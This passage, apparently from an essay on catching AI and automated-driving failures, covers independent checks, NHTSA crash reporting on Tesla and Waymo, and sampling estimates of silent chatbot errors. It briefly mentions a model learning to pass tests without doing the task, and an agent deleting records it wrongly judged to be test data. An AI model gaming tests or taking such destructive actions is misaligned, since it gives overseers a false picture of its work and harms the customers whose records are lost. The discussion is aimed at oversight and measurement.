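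A tool can be more independent than a second model. A calculator doesn't share a language model's mistakes in arithmetic, but the model still supplies the input. If a customer asks for the tax on a discounted price and the model enters the full price, the calculator correctly computes the tax on the wrong amount. A developer has to check how the model uses the tool as well as whether the tool works.

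For prompts, the closest equivalent to radar is a check that doesn't rely on a model, such as running code against tests. The result doesn't depend on any model's confidence. Open-ended requests have no such check. Even where tests exist, they cover only the cases their writers thought of, and a model trained to pass them may learn to do so without completing the task.

Agents can also check facts before they act. The agent in the earlier example could look for recent payments linked to the "test" records before deleting them. It would still have to interpret what it finds, so a limit that doesn't depend on its conclusions is safer. If its account has no permission to delete records with linked payments, it can't delete the orders even when it is certain that they are tests.

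### How failures come to light

Road crashes leave evidence, and US rules require companies to report many crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA lists these reports or the media as the source for seven of the nine Tesla crashes, and the manufacturer for the other two. The system is still slow and incomplete. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months after it happened. It also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

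Waymo can find failures that don't cause a crash, because it owns the cars and a recording can show whether a car entered a closed lane. Its safety committee met the day after the five Phoenix incidents on 19 April, and again the day after the Bay Area incidents in May.

A fix may not work even when the failure is known. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed.

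Most wrong answers from a chatbot cause no crash and never reach anyone who could count them. Someone who asks about an obscure tax rule usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Complaints therefore tend to reveal errors that are easy to notice, and a developer who relies on them will undercount the rest.

A better way to measure silent failure is to have experts check a random sample of the answers that no monitor flagged. If they check n answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged answers is below about 3/n. For 3,000 answers, that limit is about one in 1,000. Checking that many takes 100 hours at two minutes each, and a service that gives a million answers a day could still be giving up to 1,000 wrong ones.

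Random samples can also miss rare kinds of prompt. If a new topic accounts for one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including no prompts on that topic, so the model could get every one wrong without any of those failures appearing in the sample. A developer can take extra samples from a new topic, but only after someone notices it.

We can estimate how many errors two separate methods both missed by comparing what each found. Suppose users report 80 errors in a batch of answers, and a second model finds 50, including 40 of those 80. The model found half of the errors users reported. If it also found half of all errors, there are 100 in total. The two methods together found 90, so both missed about ten.

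This estimate assumes that the two methods miss errors independently. If users and the second model both tend to accept wrong answers that sound plausible, they will find many of the same obvious errors, and the estimated total will be too low. Errors that neither can recognise don't affect any of the three counts, so the estimate would be the same whether there were ten of them or 10,000.
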